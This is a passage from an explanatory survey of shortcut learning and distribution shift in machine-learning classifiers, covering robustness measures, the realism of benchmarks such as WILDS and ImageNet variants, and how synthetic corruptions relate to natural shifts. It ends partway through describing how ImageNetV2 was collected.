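# Natural distribution shifts and real-world test conditions for detecting shortcuts in machine-learning models

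## Shortcuts, distribution shifts and how robustness is measured

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on a model's training data, and on test data of the same kind, but is not the rule the model's designers intended. The usual example is a classifier (a program that assigns a label to an input) that labels a photograph "cow" whenever it shows grass. Most photographs of cows show grass, so the rule is usually right, but it fails when the cow is on a beach.

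The beach cow comes from Beery, Van Horn and Perona's *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018). They ran three photographs through a commercial image-tagging service. For cows in an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow by the sea, the top five tags were about water, beach and the absence of people. For another beach scene, they included "mammal" but not "cow". Three photographs can illustrate a failure, but they can't measure how common it is or establish what rule the tagger followed. Still, the failure is what one would expect if the tagger relied on grass to identify cows. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues used the example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) to introduce a problem they found across image recognition, language processing and game playing.

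Ordinary testing does not reveal the problem. Developers usually set aside a random part of their data before training and measure accuracy on it afterwards. In an invented example, the set-aside part holds 500 cows, 475 on grass and 25 on sand, and 500 camels, 475 on sand and 25 on grass. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" gets 950 of the 1,000 photographs right, or 95%. A classifier that uses the animal's shape and is wrong on one picture in twenty also gets 95%. Both rules get the same score because a random split gives the training and test data the same mix of backgrounds, and more photographs from the same source would not help. If the backgrounds were reversed, with 475 cows on sand and 475 camels on grass, the background rule would fall to 5%, while the shape rule would stay at 95%, provided that it ignores the background.

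In a small experiment of this kind, Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple neural network on drawings of stars and moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were in the other two. The network could tell them apart in at least three ways, by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training data indicated that shape was the intended feature. The network did very well on new drawings with the same layout, but its accuracy dropped to chance when the researchers broke the link between position and shape, so it had been using position.

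### Shortcuts and spurious correlations

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but can weaken, vanish or reverse elsewhere. Grass and the label "cow" are linked in this way in most photo collections. A shortcut exists only once a model bases its decisions on such a link. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes this distinction. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, makes it in terms of sets, where a trained model may rely on only some of the attributes that correlate spuriously with the label in a dataset. Finding a spurious correlation in a dataset is therefore a reason to suspect a shortcut, but confirming it requires testing the model itself.

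Such correlations have two origins, according to the survey. Some exist in the world. Water birds, for example, spend more time on water than land birds do. Others come from how people gathered the data, as when one photographer supplied all the pictures of water birds and signed each of them. A test set of photographs from a second source will probably lack the signature, but it will still show most water birds on water, so the tester has to look for exceptions.

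Statisticians use "spurious" in another sense, for any correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of the range of the tides, which correlates with the brightness of the night because both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but it is stable, and a model could use it to predict tides fairly well. Bell and Wang started from 65 machine-learning papers and found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, did social harm, or was one a human would not use. Tests under changed conditions directly check for failure on new data, but they address the other objections only indirectly.

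*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a formal definition that splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks during training, but carries none during deployment. Under this definition, calling a feature spurious requires saying where the model will be used. It also depends on the designers' purpose. If the task were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the plumage would be the distraction. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that no single definition is generally accepted.

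Why would a model settle on grass when the cow is in plain view? Standard training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimization or ERM, looks for the model f that minimizes the average error on the n training examples:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the loss, a penalty that grows as the prediction for input xᵢ departs from the label yᵢ. The formula has no term for how the model arrives at its answers. If two features predict the label about equally well, training tends to favor the one that is easier to learn or less noisy, which is often the spurious one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a version of this for a two-layer network. The true label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, so neither input is useful alone, while a simpler feature is only correlated with the label. During training, the simpler feature eventually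 suppresses the true pattern. This always happens when the spurious correlation is as strong as it can be.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is tested or used on. With X for the input and Y for the label,

P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y).

Data from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and data from a different one are out-of-distribution (OOD). Since P(X, Y) equals both P(X)·P(Y|X) and P(Y)·P(X|Y), researchers classify shifts by which factor changes.

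In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label, P(Y|X), stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then tested on cartoons. In label shift, some labels become more or less common but the distribution of inputs for each label, P(X|Y), stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives the example of a pneumonia outbreak, when more of the people who cough have the disease but the disease causes the same symptoms as before. In concept shift, P(Y|X) itself changes. For example, Americans in different regions have different names for the same soft drink, so the right label for a picture of a bottle depends on the region.

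Real shifts often mix these. Raschka (2024), in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, describes spam filters that encounter new kinds of email while the definition of spam also changes. No classifier can be robust to every shift. The textbook chapter describes a hypothetical case in which the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. No classifier could be prepared for that, and no one could detect the change from unlabeled pictures.

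Many studies describe shifts in terms of domains, which are groups of examples with a common origin, such as one hospital, camera, country, year or author. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, treats the training distribution as a mixture, P_train = Σ q_d·P_d, where P_d is the distribution of domain d and q_d is that domain's share. Domain generalization means testing on domains that were absent from training, such as a new hospital. In subpopulation shift, the test domains all appeared in training, but in different proportions. For example, a filter for abusive comments might be trained on data in which few comments mention a particular religion, then used where many do.

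### Why a shift can expose a shortcut

The reversed cows and camels worked as a test because the pairing of animals with backgrounds changed while the animals' appearance did not. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) state this condition precisely in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*. Let Y be the animal and V the background. Neither causes the other, but they correlate, perhaps because both depend on where the photographer was standing. Let X* be the part of the image that shows the animal's shape and markings. Makar and colleagues consider all the distributions produced by changing P(V|Y), how often each background appears with each animal, while keeping P(Y) and P(X*|Y) fixed. A predictor that uses only X* has the same expected error under every one of them. If a model's expected error differs between them, the model must be using something besides X*, which in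 this setup can only be the background.

A steady error rate does not prove that a model ignores the background, because the shift may have been too small to matter, or errors in one group may have canceled gains in another. A change in the error rate shows reliance on the background only if the intended feature stays the same, which it seldom does outside the laboratory. Moving to a new country changes the backgrounds, but also the breeds of cattle, the cameras and the light. *Not Eliminate but Aggregate* (Honda, Oka and colleagues, 2024) notes more generally that shortcuts are only one part of the problem of distribution shift. Geirhos and colleagues also require a good test to have a well-defined intended solution, since without one a fall in accuracy has no clear meaning.

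The cow rule also shows that the type of shift depends on which features are considered. If the animal alone determines the label, moving cows to the beach doesn't change P(Y|X) for whole images, so the change is a covariate shift. But for a model that uses only the background, the relation between background and label has changed.

### Three measures

The simplest measure is the ID–OOD gap, accuracy on in-distribution data minus accuracy on out-of-distribution data. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by animals' movement or body heat. It mislabeled 19.06% of the animal images from locations it was trained on and 41.04% of those from new locations, a gap of about 22 percentage points. The mix of species was similar in both sets, so it probably does not explain the gap. When the researchers cropped the images to the animals,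 the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, and the gap shrank to about 11 points. This fits the idea that the background contributed to the gap, though cropping also made the whole task easier. The error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations. Such a gap shows that something about the new locations hurt the model, and the background is one of several possible causes.

Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the group for which the model does worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, form the groups by combining the label with a suspected spurious attribute. For their Waterbirds dataset, they placed photographed water birds and land birds on water or land backgrounds, which gives four groups. Of 4,795 training images, only 56 showed a water bird on land. A model trained in the standard way had an average accuracy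 of 97.3% but only 60.0% on its worst group. A similar gap appeared in a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, where words such as "never" tend to accompany contradictions. Average accuracy was 82.5% and worst-group accuracy was 65.7%.

Both models were almost perfect on every group of their training data, including the rare ones. They had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that worked on new ones. Worst-group accuracy comes closer to identifying the shortcut than the ID–OOD gap does, because the groups isolate a particular attribute, but someone has to suspect that attribute beforehand and label the test data for it.

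Effective robustness addresses a different difficulty: better models tend to do better everywhere. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compare one model with 80% accuracy on the standard test and 75% on a shifted test with another that has 90% and 76%. The 90% model is slightly more accurate on the shifted data, yet it loses 14 points where the other loses 5. To say which is more robust, one needs to know what an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy would score. Taori and colleagues define

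ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test, and β is a trend fitted to models without any special robustness training. Such models fall close to a line on many image datasets, a pattern called accuracy on the line. The line is straight once both accuracies are on a logit scale, logit(x) = ln(x/(1−x)), which stretches out the differences near 0% and 100%. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the baseline as logit(β(x)) = w·logit(x) + b, with w and b estimated by linear regression.

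Taori and colleagues give no baseline for their two imaginary models, so the values of β in this table are invented.

| Model | acc₁ | acc₂ | Drop | β(acc₁), invented | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 5 points | 70% | 75 − 70 = +5 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 14 points | 82% | 76 − 82 = −6 points |

Model A does 5 points better on the shifted data than its standard accuracy would predict, and model B does 6 points worse. B is still one point more accurate on that data, so it is the better choice there. For this reason, Taori and colleagues add relative robustness, τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f), the change in shifted accuracy when a remedy turns model f into model f′. Effective and relative robustness can disagree. Models trained to resist tiny malicious changes to pixels averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on one set of video frames, but among models of one common design,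 the same kind of training lowered accuracy on the hardest frames by an average of 8.5 points.

Effective robustness depends heavily on its baseline. Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, with models trained on captioned pictures from another source, YFCC. The YFCC models mostly looked more robust when ImageNet was the standard test, but the ImageNet models did when the test set came from YFCC. Effective robustness can also miss shortcuts that most models share. If all the ordinary models rely on grass, β already includes the accuracy they lose by doing so, and a model with the same fault gets a ρ of zero. A ρ of zero therefore means that a model is no worse than usual, not that it is free of shortcuts.

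All three measures require a shifted test set, which somebody has to choose. The tester must decide which differences between training and test data count as natural or realistic rather than as laboratory artifacts. If accuracy falls, the tester also needs evidence that the cause was a shortcut rather than harder images, wrong labels or a changed task. Since nobody can list every condition a model will meet, the tester must also decide which shifts to try first.

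## What makes a shift natural or realistic

A test can consist entirely of real, unaltered images and still present a shift that no deployed system would face. Researchers may train a classifier on the artwork in PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and test it on the photographs. The images are unaltered, but a developer who wanted to recognize photographs would normally include some in the training data. PACS therefore meets one common criterion for a good natural test, which is based on where the images come from, but fails another, which is whether the shift could arise in use. Some researchers instead consider whether the test would be informative.

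### Where the images come from

Taori and colleagues call a shift natural if the datasets contain only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone modified existing images specifically to test robustness. By this definition, a photograph of a foggy street is natural and a clear photograph with computer-made fog is synthetic, even if the two look alike.

They tested seven natural shifts of three kinds. Consistency shifts come from video. Neighboring frames look nearly the same to a person, but a classifier may label them differently, so the test compares its accuracy on one chosen frame with its accuracy when it is scored on its worst answer among the 20 frames around it. Dataset shifts come from collecting images in a new way for classes compatible with the original ones. For ImageNetV2, researchers repeated the procedure behind the ImageNet test set, and for ObjectNet, they photographed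 objects from a few set viewpoints. The only adversarially filtered shift was ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, got wrong.

Taori and colleagues also required that people had thoroughly checked the labels, because a fall in accuracy might otherwise mean only that the new labels were worse. If the labels have been checked, an ideal classifier should do about equally well on both test sets, and people do reach similar accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNetV2.

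They chose these seven shifts because other researchers had already used them extensively and because they were concrete examples of changes a classifier should withstand. They did not sample the shifts from those that occur in deployment. They note that their set probably omits other shifts, and they did not test how well datasets represent different demographic groups. Claims about "natural shifts" based on their results therefore cover only these seven test sets.

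Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, define natural shifts slightly differently. They call a shift natural if it results from how people collected the data, and synthetic if a program could produce it by altering the input images. The two definitions agree for most datasets, but ImageNet-A is hard to classify under either because its photographs are unmodified, yet its makers chose them to defeat a classifier. Guillory and colleagues treat it as a blend of natural and adversarial shift and report it separately. Their models lost an average of 23 percentage points on the natural shifts, 33 on synthetic corruptions and 87 on ImageNet-A, so counting ImageNet-A as an ordinary natural shift would make natural shifts look much more damaging.

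### Whether the shift could arise in use

Whether a test resembles deployment depends on more than where its images come from. Koh and colleagues judge the realism of three parts of a benchmark separately: the data, the task together with its metric, and the split between training and test data. Each can be more or less realistic regardless of the others.

Data are realistic if they match what a model would plausibly have in a real application. Medical images from the latest equipment may be realistic for a well-funded hospital but not for a clinic with older machines. A task is realistic if somebody needs it done. Ecologists who set up camera traps may want to know how many individual animals of each species live in an area, so naming the species in each photograph is a less realistic task, though still useful. The metric should also reflect what users care about. Average accuracy would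 be a poor choice if conservationists mainly care about rare species. The choice of metric can also change how large a shift appears. When Koh and colleagues tested a code-completion model on unfamiliar projects, its accuracy fell by 4.9 points on all code but by 7.5 points on the names of classes and methods, which programmers mostly use such tools to complete.

Their example of an unrealistic split is a pedestrian classifier trained only on daytime photographs and tested only on nighttime ones. Although the photographs and the task are real, anyone building such a system for real use would include night photographs in the training data, so a failure on this test would mostly show the effect of an omission that developers would not make. A more realistic test would use both in training and check whether the model does worse at night, perhaps because night photographs were scarcer. This would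 change the problem from domain generalization to subpopulation shift.

Koh and colleagues choose between those two settings in the same way for their own datasets. Collecting patient data from many hospitals is difficult, so developers often train on a few and hope the model will work at others. Testing on an unseen hospital is therefore realistic. So is testing on unseen camera traps or customers, because new ones appear all the time. For the abusive-comment filter, a change in proportions is the realistic test, because its training data will usually include some comments about every large demographic group.

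These judgments depend on facts about developers and users that are not in the images, so Koh and colleagues recommend consulting people who work in the field. For the same reason, a shift can be realistic without being natural. When real data are much harder to obtain than simulated data, developers may train a model on simulated images and use it in the real world. The training images are synthetic, but the system will actually encounter the shift from simulated to real images.

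### Whether the test would be informative

Geirhos and colleagues propose three conditions for a good out-of-distribution test, none of which requires natural data or realistic use. First, the shift must be clear, though it need not be visible to people. One way to check for a shift is to train a second classifier to tell the training data from the test data. Second, the test must have a well-defined intended solution, which rules out white noise because it has no right label. Third, most current models should struggle with the test, since researchers have limited time and many conceivable shifts are uninteresting.

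The difficulty condition means tests go out of date. Geirhos and colleagues cite the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reasoning meant to rule out shortcuts. When language models began to do suspiciously well on it, researchers examined the questions and found more opportunities for shortcuts than the designers had expected.

Koh and colleagues used different conditions to select datasets for WILDS. The shift had to cause a large drop in performance. The split and the metric had to reflect a real situation, which they determined with specialists in each field. The dataset also had to offer what they call potential leverage, meaning that a model should have a fair chance of learning to handle the shift. They therefore provide training data from several domains and label each example with its domain. For instance, a training method can find signs of cancer that work across hospitals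 if it has slides from several of them, but slides from only one would give it little basis for separating the signs of cancer from that hospital's way of preparing slides.

### The criteria applied to eight datasets

The table below applies these criteria to eight datasets. Besides those already described, it includes ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet objects; ImageNet-C, which applies 15 computer-made corruptions such as blur and fog to ImageNet photographs; and Camelyon17, which contains images of tissue with or without tumors, from several hospitals. Where the researchers did not judge a dataset themselves, the entry extends their reasoning.

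| Dataset | From training to test | Unmodified images? | Plausible in use? | Informative as a test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | Original photographs to newly collected ones | Yes | Yes, as a mild change of source | Partly: accuracy falls, but no particular feature was varied |
| ObjectNet | Web photographs to objects at set angles | Yes | Partly: people rarely choose such angles | Yes: background, rotation and viewpoint are controlled |
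| ImageNet-A | Ordinary photographs to ones ResNet-50 got wrong | Yes | No: ordinary use would not filter out the easy cases | Partly: difficulty depends on the filtering model |
| ImageNet-R | Photographs to artwork and toys | Yes | Depends on the application | Yes, but more than style changes |
| PACS | Artwork to photographs, for example | Yes | Rarely | Yes: hard, with several training domains |
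| Waterbirds | Usual backgrounds to unusual ones | No | Partly: the pairings occur, but the pictures are composites | Yes: background is the suspected feature |
| Camelyon17 | Some hospitals to another | Yes | Yes | Yes, but several features may change together |
| ImageNet-C | Clean photographs to corrupted ones | No | Partly: frequency in use is unknown | Yes: the correct label stays the same |

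Camelyon17 does well on all the criteria, but Waterbirds is better for finding out which shortcut a model uses. Its pictures are artificial, but its makers controlled the background. Researchers disagree most clearly about PACS. Geirhos and colleagues list it, along with ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and ObjectNet, among their encouraging examples of out-of-distribution tests. Koh and colleagues say that real deployments seldom produce its shift from stylized images to photographs. Both judgments can be right because the two groups want different things from a test.

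Whether ImageNet-R is a realistic shift depends on the application. An image-search tool will encounter cartoons and toys, while a camera on a production line probably won't. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), who introduced the dataset in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, explain that it also depends on the training data. ImageNet's makers told annotators to leave out paintings and drawings, so ImageNet-R is a real change for a model trained on ImageNet alone. A model first trained on about a billion Instagram pictures had an error rate of 24.2% on ImageNet-R, against 57.5% for the same design without those pictures. Instagram has plenty of artwork, and Hendrycks and colleagues could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a shift for that model at all.

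ImageNet-R also changes more than style. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of synthetic images in which a shift grows gradually, notes that the objects in ImageNet-R often differ greatly in shape and perspective from those in ordinary photographs. A fall in accuracy might therefore come from distorted shapes, unusual angles or reliance on texture.

With ImageNet-C, the uncertainty concerns how often each corruption occurs. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) gives the usual definition of corruption robustness for a classifier f,

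E_{c∼C} [ P_{(x,y)∼D} ( f(c(x)) = y ) ],

which is the probability of a correct answer on a corrupted image, averaged over a set of corruptions C. In practice, researchers usually give every corruption the same weight. Nobody knows how often corruptions occur in the real world, so equal weights are a convention. A car that often drives in fog and a phone that compresses its pictures would need different ones, and the ranking of models could change with them.

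### Selecting shifts by difficulty

Both Geirhos and colleagues and Koh and colleagues prefer shifts that lower model performance, which affects what readers can infer about the world from their benchmarks. Koh and colleagues examined several real shifts but left them out of WILDS because performance hardly fell. They published those results anyway, so readers can see what the selection removed.

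One dataset was BDD100K, a large collection of driving images. Models had to identify which of nine kinds of object, such as cars, pedestrians and traffic lights, appeared in each image. In the time-of-day test, roughly half the training images showed daytime and none of the test images did, which is close to the realistic version of the pedestrian example. Accuracy rose slightly, from 87.1% on the mixed images to 89.7% on the test images. In a second test, a model trained on images from New York scored 87.9% there and 86.9% in California.

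Shifts in customer reviews were also mostly mild. Koh and colleagues trained a language model to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews written between 2000 and 2013. On reviews from 2014 to 2018, it scored at most 1.1 points lower than a model trained on reviews from those years. A similar test on Yelp reviews found a loss of about 3 points in the worst year. Results for new product categories were mixed. A model trained on books, films, household goods and electronics scored 75.2% on clothing reviews, compared with 83.0% for a model trained on clothing reviews. The difference was small or absent in most other categories, but the true loss may be larger because some of the comparison models had less training data.

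Koh and colleagues dropped other datasets for different reasons. In a task that involved predicting where proteins bind to DNA, average precision for one protein fell substantially on new types of cell, from 54.1 to 42.9. But training was unstable, and the results varied too much between cell types for a reliable benchmark. In data on police stops in New York, a model's precision in predicting who carried a weapon differed widely between racial groups and boroughs. Training the model only on the group or borough with the lowest precision changed precision there by less than 0.005, so a shortage of training data on those groups did not seem to cause the differences. They suggest that the available features may be less informative for those groups.

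Because of this selection, WILDS cannot show how often real shifts do harm. To take invented numbers, suppose researchers examine 40 real shifts, find a large loss in 10, and build a benchmark from those 10. Every dataset in the benchmark will show a large loss, although only a quarter of the candidates did. Even the full 40 would show the rate among deployed systems only if the researchers had sampled them from actual deployments, and none of these collections was sampled that way.

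A small drop in performance doesn't prove that a shift is harmless. Koh and colleagues suspect that their driving task was too easy. Recognizing that a picture contains a car at night may take no more than a pair of tail lights. Drawing an accurate box around the car is harder, and earlier researchers found that performance on tasks of that kind did fall outside daytime. The drop may also be small because the model performs poorly even without the shift. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for programs that predict how road users will move, therefore compares each model with a naive predictor that has neither a map nor information about other road users, to check whether the model is any good. It also compares the model with the same model trained without the shift, to measure how much the shift reduced performance.

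There is still a good case for choosing shifts that reduce performance. Researchers can't test a remedy on a shift that causes no loss, because there is no lost performance to recover. Labeling test data is expensive, and tests on harmless shifts hardly separate one method from another. Someone searching for shortcuts also learns more from a failure, which they can investigate, than from a steady score. These reasons justify the choice for people who develop remedies, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a system would also want to see the results on harmless shifts.

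Filtering test examples by their difficulty for a particular model has another drawback. A very low score may reflect the choice of that model more than a lasting weakness. Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNet-A rose sharply once models surpassed ResNet-50, the classifier used to filter the images. Less accurate models scored close to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Above ResNet-50's level, each extra percentage point on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A, so better models quickly closed the gap. On the unfiltered datasets, accuracy dropped less at first, but later models made up the loss slowly. Something similar happened in language processing with Swag, a filtered test of common-sense reasoning. The best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%, but two months later a new model called BERT scored 86%.

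WILDS used a milder form of selection, since Koh and colleagues chose whole datasets rather than individual examples that a model got wrong. Its performance drops are less likely to disappear when a new model is tested, though they were also measured on the standard models of the time.

### Does robustness to synthetic shifts carry over?

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, collecting about a billion predictions, to see whether models that withstand synthetic changes also withstand natural ones. If they did, the distinction would matter little in practice, and researchers could add noise to existing photographs instead of collecting and labeling new ones. The models included 78 trained in the standard way and 86 with a measure meant to improve robustness. The synthetic conditions included 38 kinds of corruption, images redrawn in artistic styles, and adversarial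 attacks, which are tiny pixel changes chosen to cause errors.

They computed each model's effective robustness, its accuracy beyond what its ordinary test accuracy predicts, under the synthetic shifts and on ImageNetV2, then correlated the two across models that had received more than standard training. A correlation coefficient r of 1 would mean that the two rose together along a straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relation. For corruptions r was 0.24, and for adversarial attacks it was −0.05. Robustness to corruptions therefore accounted for only about 6% (r²) of the variation in robustness on ImageNetV2. Comparisons with the other natural shifts led to similar conclusions.

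Such a relation is hard to detect on ImageNetV2 because effective robustness varies so little there that small measurement errors can hide a real correlation. The standard models fall almost perfectly on a line, and the outliers that Taori and colleagues single out among the more accurate models gained only 1.1 to 2.1 points. Taori and colleagues also warn that they averaged many corruptions together, and that some were more informative individually. Brightness changes and blur were more closely related to the dataset shifts, and adversarial attacks to the consistency shifts. But models trained on brightened or blurred images gained no substantial robustness on the dataset shifts.

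Hendrycks and colleagues challenged the division between synthetic and natural shifts. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that every method that helped with ImageNet-C also helped with these. They also trained models on distorted images. The strongest combination was AugMix, which chains simple edits such as shifts and color reductions, with DeepAugment, which passes each picture through an image-processing network whose internal workings they had deliberately disturbed. On ImageNet-R, this combination lowered a ResNet-50's error rate from 63.9% to 53.2%. Its error rate on ordinary photographs of the same classes went from 7.9% to 8.0%, so the gain did not come from a generally better classifier.

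Taori and colleagues accept this result, and their analysis gives the same combination an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. Synthetic training thus helps on some natural shifts and not on others, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Hendrycks and colleagues found that synthetic training did little for photographs of clothing in which size, viewpoint, zoom or occlusion had changed. These changes lowered the standard model's score from 77.6 to 55.1, and the best of the team's augmentations raised it only to 57.3. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that distorted training images mainly reduce reliance on texture. That would explain why such images helped more with paintings and blurry photographs, where texture changes, than with the clothing photographs, where texture stays the same.

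If so, whether an image is natural matters less than which of its features changed. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, reached a compatible result by asking which corruptions a benchmark should contain. Many corruptions test nearly the same thing. Noise and blur, for example, both damage fine detail, so a benchmark with a lot of them gives that one weakness too much weight. Laugros and colleagues measured the overlap between two corruptions by training one model on each, and a third on clean images only. Let R be a model's accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. The overlap between corruptions 1 and 2 is

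O = max{0, ½ · [ (R₂(m₁) − R₂(s)) / (R₂(m₂) − R₂(s)) + (R₁(m₂) − R₁(s)) / (R₁(m₁) − R₁(s)) ]},

where m₁ and m₂ are the models trained on corruptions 1 and 2, s is the model trained on clean images, and the subscript of R gives the corruption used in the test. The first fraction is the share of the benefit of training on corruption 2 that a model gets by training on corruption 1 instead. As an invented example, suppose that R on blurred images is 0.50 for the clean model, 0.80 after training on blur and 0.65 after training on noise. Noise training then delivers half the benefit, 0.15 out of 0.30. If blur training delivers a quarter of the benefit in the other direction, the overlap is (0.50 + 0.25)/2, or 0.375.

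Laugros and colleagues sorted 40 corruptions into six categories by their patterns of overlap. Most of the categories had a recognizable theme, such as blurs, lighting or color. They then built thousands of random benchmarks and measured how well the accuracy drops of 21 models on each one correlated with their drops on five natural test sets. With six corruptions in total, the average correlation rose from 0.668 when they came from two categories to 0.716 when they came from all six. Taking unequal numbers from each category lowered the correlation. The best benchmarks had three corruptions from every category and reached 0.748, against 0.702 for ImageNet-C and 0.650 for ImageNet-P, an older set of subtly altered image sequences. On ImageNetV2, however, the new benchmarks reached only 0.785, against 0.857 for ImageNet-C and 0.920 for ImageNet-P, and the researchers had no explanation for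 this.

Laugros and colleagues found a correlation of 0.857 between robustness to corruptions and robustness to ImageNetV2, while Taori and colleagues found 0.24. Much of the difference probably comes from how they measured robustness. Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, while Taori and colleagues used effective robustness, which removes the part that ordinary accuracy predicts. Suppose good models lose 8 points on ImageNetV2 and 20 on corrupted images, while poor models lose 12 and 40. The drops are perfectly correlated, but every model could still have an effective robustness of zero. Laugros and colleagues state that their models had comparable ordinary accuracy, but the models range from the small ResNet-18 to a much larger network pretrained on far more data, so general quality probably still plays a part. Their result supports using corruptions to guess which of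 several models will lose less accuracy on natural images, but it doesn't show that effective robustness to corruptions carries over to natural images.

A later comparison used real bad weather. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, studied semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image, for example as road or car. All the models had trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. The researchers tested them on Cityscapes images with 15 synthetic corruptions and on real street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The average score under the corruptions correlated with the score in real conditions at 0.759. The individual results were much less even:

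| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The synthetic snow was the best predictor, even though it didn't look like real snow. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. A corruption's name and appearance therefore don't reliably show which real conditions it can represent, so researchers have to check it against real data before using it as a substitute.

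Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall correlation that researchers don't need to photograph bad weather. That conclusion is too strong for anyone concerned mainly with fog or darkness. Like Laugros and colleagues, they also compared raw scores, so some of the agreement may only mean that better models do better everywhere. Averages can also hide changes in ranking. *CNS-Bench* found that the order of the models changed across seven levels of altered contrast from ImageNet-C, and therefore argues against relying on a single average.

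### Control and realism

All these correlations concern the ranking of many models, but someone looking for a shortcut usually wants to know what one model relies on. A synthetic change can be valuable for that even if the results predict nothing about performance on natural test sets. If a model changes its answer when an experimenter puts the same bird on a different background, the background is the likely reason, although the model may be responding to traces of the editing. Taori and colleagues say that their results are no reason to stop studying synthetic changes.

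Natural data rarely allow such a clean comparison. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives the example of researchers who build a training set of older women and younger men to see whether a gender classifier will use age as a shortcut. They can control age and gender by choosing the photographs, but other attributes, such as skin tone, may unintentionally differ between the groups. With fully synthetic data, they could control those attributes too.

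Researchers can recover part of that control by using records about each photograph. Hendrycks and colleagues used Google Street View images of shop fronts, labelled by type of business. They trained models on pictures taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a new camera system, then changed the camera, the year or the country one at a time. A standard model had an error rate of 27.2% on ordinary test images, 28.6% on images from the old camera, and 27.7% and 28.3% on images from 2017 and 2018. On images from France, its error rate was 56.7%. Training on distorted images made little difference to the French results, with error rates between 55.4% and 59.3%. The photographs were unmodified, and a business might well want to use such a model in a new country. The design makes the camera and the year unlikely causes of the failure in France, but it doesn't identify the feature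 responsible, because French buildings and shop designs both look different.

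## Collecting new photographs to test image classifiers

The Street View researchers could vary the camera, year and country one at a time because each picture came with a record of all three. Few collections have such records, so researchers who want a new test often gather the photographs themselves. Many of these tests are for ImageNet classifiers, whose standard test set has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes. The method of gathering the new photographs determines how they differ from ImageNet's, and therefore what a drop in accuracy can mean.

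Most of the published results come from models built between 2012 and 2020. They are out of date as a measure of what classifiers can do, but they still show how each kind of test behaves.

### Repeating the original procedure

By 2019, researchers had been tuning their models against the same ImageNet test photographs for years, so the models might have become good at those photographs but not at new ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a second test set, ImageNetV2, following ImageNet's documented procedure. They searched Flickr, a photo-sharing site, for pictures uploaded in about the same years as the originals. They then hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 candidate pictures with the definition of a class and selected the pictures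 that belonged to it.

A picture's selection frequency is the fraction of workers who select it for its class. If seven of ten workers pick a photograph as a goldfish, its selection frequency is 0.7. Pictures with high selection frequencies tend to be easy to recognize. Recht and colleagues mixed some of the original ImageNet photographs into the grids and found that these averaged 0.71. They then assembled three test sets, each with ten pictures per class, from a single pool of new candidates and removed wrongly labeled pictures by hand.

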